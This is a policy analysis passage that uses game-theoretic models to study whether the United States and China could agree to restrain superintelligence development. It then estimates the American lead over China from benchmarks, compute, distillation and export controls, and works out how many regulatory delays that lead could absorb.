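Suppose countries A and B can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. Each values winning the race at +10, losing it at −10 and a catastrophe at −90. If neither builds superintelligence, both get 0. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first, and the chance of a catastrophe is the same as if only one raced.

With a 5% chance of catastrophe, a country that races alone can expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = +5. The expected results are:

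| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 0, B 0 | A −14, B +5 |
| **A races** | A +5, B −14 | A −4.5, B −4.5 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (+5 against 0) or races (−4.5 against −14), and the same is true for B. Both therefore race, though both would be better off if both held back. The two developers in the earlier example, who each gained by skipping safety tests, faced the same kind of dilemma. Here too, a promise alone would fail, but a penalty worth more than 5 would make each country hold back if it expected the other to do so.

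With a 20% chance of catastrophe, the game changes:

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 0, B 0 | A −26, B −10 |
| **A races** | A −10, B −26 | A −18, B −18 |

A country that races alone now expects to lose 10, so neither wants to be the one that ends mutual restraint. But if A expects B to race, A still does better by racing, so a race is stable too. This situation is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Each country needs good reason to believe that the other is holding back, but neither needs to threaten punishment, so inspections matter more than sanctions.

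Now suppose that each country's project carries its own 20% chance of catastrophe, so that two projects together carry a 36% chance:

| Harmony | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 0, B 0 | A −26, B −10 |
| **A races** | A −10, B −26 | A −32.4, B −32.4 |

Here A does better by holding back even if B races, because a second project would add to a danger that A shares. Neither country needs an agreement with the other.

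The change from a dilemma to a stag hunt depends on the value of winning (W), the cost of a catastrophe (D) and the chance of one (p). Racing alone stops being worthwhile when pD is larger than (1 − p)W, or

p > W/(W + D).

The threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, as in the tables. It is 1% if a catastrophe is 99 times as bad, and 50% if the two are equal. People who expect enormous benefits from superintelligence will put the threshold higher. A ruler who thought it would cure aging in time to save their own life might accept a considerable risk.

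The formula does not include the harm from losing to the rival, so fear of a Chinese victory gives the United States no reason to abandon restraint while China is also holding back. But the greater that harm, the riskier it is to trust China. With a 20% chance of catastrophe, A should hold back if it thinks B is at least 44% likely to do the same. If losing were twice as bad, A would need to be 55% sure. With an 11% chance of catastrophe, just past the threshold, A would need to be 90% sure even if losing were only as bad as first assumed. Countries in a stag hunt this close to the threshold may need verification nearly as good as a treaty with penalties would require.

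### The prize and the shared risk

A similar threshold appears in a model from the research organization RAND, though it assumes that one of two equal countries is certain to build AGI. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let each country choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less work on reducing risk. F is the value of getting there first, S is the value of coming second, and x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating rival. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

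(0.5 − x)(F − S) > c.

If c is larger, they are in a coordination game with the same two stable outcomes as the stag hunt.

Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a country that keeps to the baseline pace has a 30% chance of beating an accelerating rival. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%, a gain of 0.2 × 80 = 16. A shared loss of 10 from acceleration is too small to discourage it, while a shared loss of 20 makes mutual restraint stable.

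Countries can also respond to each other over time. In the repeated version of the model, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. One strategy is to keep to the baseline pace until the other country accelerates, then accelerate for good. Suppose the shared cost is 10, which produces a dilemma when the countries choose only once. Suppose also that a country earns 3 in a round when it alone accelerates, and 1 when both choose the same pace. By Abraham and colleagues' formula, the threat of retaliation keeps both at the baseline pace as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about 57%. If each country had to fix its pace at the start, both would accelerate.

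A round is, in effect, the time it takes one country to notice that the other has sped up and to respond. The longer that takes, the more likely AGI is to arrive before any retaliation can matter. Retaliation works better in this model than in Han and colleagues' short race, where the prize was close. This is a reason to agree on restraint well before either country thinks it is about to build AGI.

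*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models the United States and China as able to attack each other's progress. In a single-round game, they end up sabotaging each other even though cooperation would bring more economic growth. Conditions for cooperation can appear once the model includes existential risks that build up over time.

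Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, objects that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins. In Tan's model the race is already under way, the rival is accelerating, and whoever comes second gets almost nothing. A catastrophe would hit both countries no matter who caused it, so the harm to a country is the same whether it deploys or waits, and doesn't affect its decision. Similarly, in the stag hunt above, if B is going to race, A gains 8 by racing too, however bad a catastrophe would be. Tan finds that a worse catastrophe enlarges what the paper calls the "suicide region," where countries deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan also thinks that smaller disasters would not stop the race.

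This is a good reason not to expect fear alone to end a race, but it does not show that two countries that stopped together would start again. The result also assumes that A's caution does nothing to reduce the danger while B races. In the harmony example, A's caution does reduce it, and A holds back. Much of the dispute about which game countries are playing is therefore about how much safer the world is when one country is careful and the other isn't.

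### When one country is ahead

The models so far treat the two countries as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give one of them a lead and ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve each country's own interest. Two of the seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. Their model has five quantities:

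- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, with 0 meaning that the countries are level.
- σ is uncertainty about the technology. When it is low, even a small lead nearly settles the race.
- s is safety, which is 1 for a country that holds back and 0.85 for one that races. The winner's system causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s, so a racing winner brings a 15% risk.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a rival whose system is safe is worth 1 − W.
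- C is the cost of a catastrophe, on the same scale.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that "pauses" still develops superintelligence, but it does so with maximum safety and gives up 0.15 of capability relative to a rival that races. This is closer to slowing down than to stopping, and the country can still win.

Each country has two thresholds for C. Above the lower one, it holds back if its rival does. Above the higher one, it holds back even if its rival races. Let R be the rival's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice, and let b = (1 − s)/σ. The thresholds are then:

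- Hold back if the rival does: C ≥ W(1 − e⁻ᵇ)R/(1 − s) − 1
- Hold back even if the rival races: C ≥ sW(eᵇ − 1)R/(1 − s) − 1

With W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, these simplify to about 5.2R − 1 and 19.7R − 1. Two thresholds for each country make four in all, and together they produce what Roussel and colleagues call four worlds. In Preemption, both countries race. In Trust, they are in a stag hunt. In Subversion, the leader holds back and the follower races. In Safe Harmony, both hold back. The formulas put the boundaries at these values of C:

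| Lead (Δ) | Leader's chance of winning if both choose the same | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | none | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | none | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | below 1.35 | none | 1.35 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 95% | none | none | below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

When the countries are level, assurance decides the outcome across a wide range. Once the lead passes about 0.13, the leader no longer needs assurance, because whenever the follower would copy its restraint, the leader prefers to be careful even if the follower races. The follower becomes less willing to copy that restraint as the lead grows, since racing is its only real hope of winning. But with these settings, once C is above about 4.2, the follower copies the leader's restraint however large the lead.

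The payoffs in the three games give a C of 4, because a catastrophe (−90) is four times as far below losing (−10) as winning (+10) is above it. With that C, evenly matched countries would need assurance, while a leader with a lead of 0.2 could hold back and expect the follower to do the same. A small change in C would alter the second result.

Restraint is easier when there is less to win. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, level countries enter the Trust range at a C of 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 has about the same effect, because countries that are unsure whether a sprint would win have less reason to risk a catastrophe. It also lowers the C at which they hold back without assurance from 8.9 to 2.2.

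### What a law in the leading country could achieve

Roussel and colleagues use the model to defend a moratorium and do not work out what regulation by one country would achieve. Their formulas give the answer if a national law is treated as a rule that holds the leader to maximum safety but does not bind the follower. With a lead of 0.2 and a C above 3.6, the law would be enough without a treaty, because the follower would hold back in response. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 15% to zero, and the leader would keep its 88% chance of winning.

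If C is between 1.35 and 3.6, the follower races on and recovers 0.15 of the 0.2 by which it trails. The law still makes the world safer, but at a price:

| | Leader wins safely | Follower wins safely | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lead of 0.2, both race** | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| **Lead of 0.2, only the leader holds back** | 62% | 32% | 5.7% |
| **Level, both race** | 42.5% | 42.5% | 15% |
| **Level, only one holds back** | 18% | 69% | 12% |

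The law would lower the leader's chance of winning, safely or not, from 88% to 62%. Its government would accept this because it cares enough about avoiding a catastrophe. A treaty that also bound the follower could remove the remaining 5.7% risk of catastrophe and restore the leader's 88% chance of winning. If C is below 1.35, the law would reduce the risk by just as much, but the leader's government would prefer to race.

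Without a lead, the same law achieves much less. The risk falls only to about 12%, and the careful country's chance of winning drops from 50% to 18%. The result is better if C is in the Trust range and the rival can see that the law is binding before choosing. The rival would then prefer to hold back, so the law would provide the assurance that countries in a stag hunt need. Legislating first would still be a large risk, because the country would be left with the 18% chance if the rival misread the law or did not believe in it.

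These results rest on the strong assumption that the race ends when somebody wins. In that case, a leader that finishes safely protects everyone, as a single country could by deflecting an asteroid. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might go on to build its own system. If a racing follower always did so, with the same 15% chance of disaster, the leader's care would not reduce the total risk below 15%.

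*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) partly drops that assumption and reaches a less favorable result. In Gan's model, danger accumulates month by month from both countries' systems, so a follower can add to it before anyone has won. Gan tests a ceiling on the leader's monthly risk and a requirement that its companies use only older models in their research, while the follower keeps racing. Both rules lower the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raise the overall chance of one. They slow the leader mainly near the end of the race, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability. The figures come from an illustrative scenario, not measurements, but they show that a domestic slowdown can backfire if it is badly timed.

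### A follower that is close but behind

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a larger lead makes the leader more careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds that a lead can also make the follower more reckless. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time. At each step, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version gives the state a better chance of a decisive advantage but carries a higher risk of a disaster that harms both states.

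A follower has only crude technology, so it must take a large risk to compete. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from technology it understands better. A follower that is very hostile to the leader, and whose crude technology has a reasonable chance of working, will gamble while it is behind and become more careful once it catches up. If it is only moderately hostile, or too far behind for a gamble to work, it waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to the end of a race, where runners far behind give up but those slightly behind know they can win only by cutting a corner.

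China could plausibly be that kind of follower if its government saw American dominance as nearly intolerable and its companies were only months behind. Export controls that kept it slightly behind might then be worse than either a large American lead or no lead. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading their results as advice to widen or narrow the gap. They would rather reduce hostility, and doing so never increases the risk in their model. *The IAEA Solution* examines a deal in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower gives up one kind of technology in return.

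Safety research can backfire in this model too. In one example with fairly low hostility, both states always deploy their most powerful technology if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above that level, the follower can be willing to wait. Cutting the chance from 18% to 16% could make a disaster more likely overall, because the follower might no longer wait. Larger cuts do reduce the total risk. A leader deciding whether to share a safety technique would need to know how much safer it makes the rival's system, and whether the rival was already willing to deploy that system.

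A leader may also have to give up its lead to get restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can change speed at any time, and think that their results might also apply to the United States and China. Knowledge about safety advances at a steady speed g, measured against a top development speed of 1. A disaster becomes possible when the more capable company moves ahead of what that knowledge can make safe. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. What happens depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous a race would be:

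- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race, and pacing together forever is not stable.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and an unconditional race is not.

When λ is low, the companies earn more by racing than by pacing, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. The public might still be worse off, since the model counts only profits. In the middle range of λ, the companies are in something like a stag hunt. The leader stays at the edge of what is safe while the follower races to catch up, and then both move at the speed of safety research. In one example, a leader that slows down this way against a rival that never slows loses only about 1.5% of its expected profits, compared with racing from the start. But even when this works, the leader ends up level with its rival, so a government cannot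 use it to slow down and also stay ahead.

### What rivals know about each other

Countries need information to reassure each other, but learning how capable a rival is can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues found this in a model where the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck through a number called decisiveness, which is 0 when winning is pure chance and rises as small advantages matter more. The race is usually more dangerous when decisiveness is high, because a small cut in safety then raises the chance of winning by more.

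When two states can see each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners on safety. Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness, the inverse of the uncertainty in Roussel and colleagues' formulas. In an example with very hostile states, openness is safer than secrecy up to a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it. The worked case above has an uncertainty of 0.1, which gives a decisiveness of 10. At an uncertainty of 0.2, decisiveness would be 5 and openness would help. Decisiveness is unlikely to be measurable for AI, so the models don't settle whether governments should publish what their best systems can do.

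Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages," and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid buildup, and by 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Accurate information might have prevented the buildup. It had the opposite effect when the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite. The launch showed the Americans that they were close behind in a race they had not been hurrying to win, and they launched their own satellite four months later. These cases were chosen to fit the theory, and both episodes may have other explanations.

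The same paper also complicates the idea that shared danger encourages restraint. When overall safety is an average of both states' efforts, each state's care makes less difference, so each takes less care. In the harmony example, by contrast, a second project added a separate danger, which gave each country more reason to hold back. Whether a careless rival weakens or strengthens the case for caution depends on which description fits AI better.

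In Fudenberg and Koh's model, openness also makes companies that are pacing together more likely to continue, because they find out quickly when one of them speeds up. If new capabilities stay hidden inside a company until release, a longer delay lets it build a larger lead before its rival can react. When the risk is high enough, pacing is stable however long the delay, but in the middle range of risk, too long a delay can make pacing fail. Inspections of internal models are therefore most valuable in that middle range.

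### Companies, beliefs and other countries

Most of these models treat a country as a single decision-maker. Real governments have to control competing companies, and Roussel and colleagues add that a party facing an election may put short-term gains ahead of the national interest. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), estimates how much competition between companies matters. In its scenario, three companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that served their joint interest would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If only one company slowed to that pace, its rivals would slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit would disappear.

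The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions, and the model has no foreign rival that could exploit the delay. It still supports the view that restraint may be in a country's interest while every company there has reason to race, so even countries in harmony would need domestic law.

Differences in belief are a more serious problem for the argument from self-interest. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks and benefits the same way, and Roussel and colleagues assume that both face the same known cost of catastrophe. Suppose instead that, in the first two games, A puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and B puts it at 5%. A would hold back if B did, but B prefers to race whatever A does. If A knows this, it races too. Assurances from A would not help, because B isn't worried about A's intentions. A would have to threaten B with a penalty or persuade it that the chance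 is above 10%.

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control of AI is growing. They cite open letters, American opinion polls, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and the government safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence that experts and the public are worried, but weaker evidence that the people who would decide on restraint are. The Trump administration wants to stay ahead, and Scott Alexander doubts that China's leaders believe in superintelligence.

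Mutual restraint in a stag hunt would be harder with more countries. With an 11% chance of catastrophe, A had to be 90% sure that B would hold back, so it can hold back if it thinks B is 95% likely to. With three such rivals deciding independently, the chance that all of them hold back is only 86%, and A would race if a single racer is enough to make the arrangement fail. Roussel and colleagues also expect that adding countries would shrink the range in which a moratorium is in everyone's interest. Restraint that suits the United States and China today could therefore fail if a third country came close to the frontier.

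## How large the lead is and how much delay it can pay for

A country that regulates alone can slow its developers without being overtaken only if it has a lead. Published estimates of the American lead over China range from almost nothing to more than a year, mainly because they measure different things.

### Months behind

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares when American and Chinese models reached the same level. By this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

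DeepSeek-V3.2, released on December 1, 2025, scored 144.6, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored eight months earlier, at the end of March. Google's best model in December, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 9.4 points higher than DeepSeek-V3.2. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a 9.4-point lead also equals eight months. But Epoch AI's margin of error for DeepSeek's score runs from about 141 to 147, so the gap could have been anywhere from six to 11 months.

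The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes similar comparisons, partly with tests it keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December, a gap of six months. In cyberattacks, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months.

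Later estimates are close to Epoch AI's average. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, the best Chinese models do about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It adds that tighter limits on chips and distillation could extend the Chinese lag to as much as nine months.

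People on opposite sides of the argument about regulation accept similar estimates of the US lead. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks as saying that the United States is six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts." Amodei estimates six to twelve months and wants to use some of that lead to allow for delay.

### Why some comparisons show almost no gap

According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3% and called it the lowest on record. The two figures presumably come from different measures, since 2.7% is lower.

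Neither percentage says much about time. When two models both score close to 100% on a test, the difference between them is small even if a harder test would separate them widely. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview include both kinds of test:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics for high schools | 98.6% | 99.5% |
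| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported problems in software | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| ExploitBench | Turning known flaws into working attacks | 21.4% | 57.2% |

China appears to have caught up only when the first two rows are read alone. PortBench is the only private test in the table, so Z.ai could not have trained on its answers, even by accident. On a software test of its own, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

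Measuring the lead in months can also understate the gap in ability when the leader has just made a big advance. GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind in cyberattacks, yet it scored far below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

Users' preferences are another way to compare models, but they are less relevant than hacking tests to decisions about catastrophic risk. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8 and had finished ahead of it in the text ranking on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. A week after Kimi K3's release, British and American government testers found it well behind at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network,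 while the most capable American models completed 28.5.

The size of the lead also depends on the date of the comparison. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index in July but had fallen to ninth by September as American companies released new models. By late November, its successor scored 47 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Part of that gap may come from tests that Artificial Analysis had recently added, on which Chinese models do worse. Because the gap shifts with each major release, an average over several years is a better basis for a law than the latest ranking.

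Most of these comparisons also leave out models that companies have built but not released. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while there is evidence that Chinese companies release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds two months to the American lead, which would make the average lead about nine months, but the two months are the article's own guess.

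### The gap in computing power

The United States is much further ahead in compute than in models. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Analysts make this conversion by dividing a chip's peak speed by an H100's, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* In November 2026, Epoch AI put the site, one of China's largest, at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

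The world's largest data center had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and the size of the largest has since doubled every seven months. The data center in Horinger, China, is therefore more than two years behind the largest American site, while Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones.

One site may not represent a whole country, and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk cites an Institute for Progress estimate that, with rented chips included, the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals. The institute calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capability has grown with compute in the past.

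A sixteenfold compute advantage gives a lead of only 13 months because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If that relationship holds, a law that halved the compute American companies could use for development would shorten their lead by about three months. This would be a one-time loss unless the law became stricter or China's compute grew faster than America's. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that limits on compute would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it.

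### How the follower catches up

The measured gap is about half of the 13 months expected from compute alone. The Institute for Progress attributes the difference, about 6.5 months, to distillation. ChinaTalk thinks China gains somewhat more than that from following the United States. A company a few months behind can also buy training data more cheaply, copy techniques that others have shown to work, and learn from researchers' blog posts and conversations.

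Distillation became a diplomatic dispute in September 2026, when the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency said that Chinese companies had extracted capabilities from American models "at an industrial scale" since at least late 2024. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government was probably aware. The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* reports that the agencies said the practice made development times "significantly shorter."

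China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The foreign ministry credited China's progress to its own "self-reliance and strength in science and technology."

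The denial is partly a dispute about whether distillation is wrong, and the two governments could disagree about that while agreeing that it happens. The evidence of its scale is better than the evidence of its effect. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic disclosed 16 million exchanges by Chinese companies in February and 151 million in a single Alibaba campaign in September. Those numbers suggest that the companies found the outputs useful, but they don't measure how many months the outputs saved. ChinaTalk calls the evidence behind the 6.5-month estimate scarce, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says Chinese progress is "really not a distillation story."

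American companies are trying to stop distillation by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for suspicious requests. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reports that distillation campaigns have used fake accounts and stolen payment cards. Some resellers of access to American models also sell the models' answers as training data. Coding ability is especially hard to protect because users can see and test the code a model writes. It is also the skill most useful for automating AI research, so distillation may help a rival most in the area where a slowdown matters most.

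Copying alone is unlikely to put a follower ahead. Epoch AI doubts that companies can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute by learning from the leaders. Even a follower that understood a new technique immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving during that time.

Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would be much faster because it would give the thief the model itself. American companies cannot yet reliably keep out the most capable state attackers. A waiting period could make a theft more damaging. If spies stole a model during a 90-day wait, their country's developers could use it for research immediately, while the company that built it could not.

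Developers can also give up a lead by releasing a model's weights. Epoch AI finds that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The lead over China is therefore also roughly the time before anyone with enough chips can run a model of similar ability. CAISI warns that people who run such models themselves can remove the safeguards.

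Falling costs bring the same capability within reach of smaller developers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. Epoch AI estimated in September that it was falling about 13-fold a year. That figure is for using models, but if training costs fell as fast, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's budget could afford the same capability about 13 months later, and one with a thousandth could afford it in under three years. A slowdown at the frontier might also slow the research that makes AI cheaper, but it would not reverse savings that developers already know how to make.

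### Whether export controls lengthen the lead

In *2028 AI Leadership*, Anthropic calls the American limits on chip sales to China "incredibly successful," but the company benefits commercially from those limits, so independent evidence is more useful.

Some of that evidence comes from delays at Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. The US Commerce Department had recently tightened its rules on data centers elsewhere in Asia that rent chips to Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis, which studies the chip industry, reports that DeepSeek delayed a model because it was using Huawei's chips.

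Some chips also get past the controls. Stewart mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. They do not explain the whole compute gap either. Chinese companies would probably have fewer chips even without the controls, because American companies have far more money to spend. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

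Relaxing the controls would matter more than these leaks. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

The main argument against the controls is that they encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would eventually make them useless. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips to rely less on Nvidia. But SemiAnalysis says Beijing plans for the long term and knows it must secure its own supply, so China would probably pursue independence even without the controls, though perhaps less urgently.

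Progress toward that goal is slow. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on, as Huawei in 2026. Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of this memory and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these figures imply that Nvidia produces about 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and will produce about 100 times as much in 2028. Epoch AI also describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and full of bugs, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

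If the most dangerous period comes before about 2030, the controls are likely to lengthen the lead for as long as it matters. But if making AI safe takes decades, a more independent Chinese chip industry could eventually shorten the United States' lead by more than the controls had lengthened it.

### How many delays the lead covers

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days between generations gives a way to test how far the lead would go. Let L be the lead, h the length of each wait, and f the share of each wait by which the follower is also slowed because it has no newer American models to learn from. Each wait then reduces the lead by h(1 − f), and the number of generations the lead covers is

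n = L / (h(1 − f)).

Here L is seven months, the average that Epoch AI measured. The calculation assumes that every American company waits the full time with each generation, makes no progress while it waits, and otherwise keeps pace with China.

If China does not slow down at all (f = 0), a 60-day wait shortens the lead by two months and a 90-day wait shortens it by three. The United States could delay three model generations by 60 days each, or two by 90 days each, and still be slightly ahead.

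Now suppose China is slowed by half of each delay, so f is 0.5. This is also an assumption, but it fits the AI Futures Project's estimates that the lead is four to eight months and that catching up would take about a year, which imply an f between about one-third and two-thirds. A seven-month lead would then cover seven waits of 60 days or four of 90.

The table gives the number of complete waits for three leads:

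| Lead | 60 days, China keeps its pace | 90 days, China keeps its pace | 60 days, China slowed by half | 90 days, China slowed by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch AI's smallest gap) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 months (Epoch AI's average) | 3 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 9 months (average plus ChinaTalk's two months) | 4 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

In some cases, the last wait leaves the two countries level. A government with a seven-month lead that wanted to stay at least three months ahead could delay for only four months, so the first row would apply.

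The period the waits would cover depends on how quickly companies build models. If each generation takes four months to build, three generations with a 60-day wait each take a year and a half. If automation cuts the building time to two weeks, they take seven and a half months.

The share f would probably change. As China got closer, it would have less to learn from American models and rely more on its own research, so later waits would shorten the lead more than earlier ones.

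For the same reason, stopping distillation would help less than the longer lead suggests. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American progress. But in that case China also would not slow down when American companies did, so f would be 0 and the lead would allow 13 to 14 months of delay, about the same as a seven-month lead with f at 0.5, which allows 14. A plan that assumes both a longer lead from stopping distillation and a follower that still slows down with the leader counts much of the same advantage twice.

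Delaying a model's public release uses up less of the lead than delaying its use in research. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies kept developing but held back new models for six more months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of material to learn from, so the true gap might stay the same or grow. The extra time would allow more testing before the public could use a model, but it would not slow capability growth or prevent an accident inside a company, like OpenAI's in July.

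China might also speed up for reasons unrelated to American models. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, finds that several advantages people attribute to China matter little over the length of a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power cannot replace missing chips. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. These are reasons to doubt a sudden surge, though a large sale of American chips could still cause one.

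### How much time safety work needs

A lead of L allows a total delay of L/(1 − f), where f is the fraction by which China is slowed during the delay. The total is the same whether a government waits once or several times. A seven-month lead allows seven months if China keeps its pace and 14 if China is slowed by half. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. With a seven-month lead, a one-year delay would require China to be slowed by about 42%, and a two-year delay by about 71%. MIRI talks of decades, and if safety took 20 years, China would have to be slowed by about 97%, almost to a stop.

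On these numbers, an American slowdown could plausibly gain as much time as the shorter of Amodei's two periods and might gain as much as the longer one, but it could not gain decades.

Nobody knows how much time is needed. The estimates of one year, two years and several decades are judgments by people who see the problem differently, and no one has measured how much safer extra months make AI. The time needed also depends on how it is used. Two months of detailed study of a powerful new model by outside researchers may be worth more than a year spent on weaker models.

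It is also uncertain how large a lead the United States needs. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they favored implied that a larger lead was always better. Qian worries that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI. Supporters of a slowdown can't show that the United States has a large enough lead unless they say how large it has to be.

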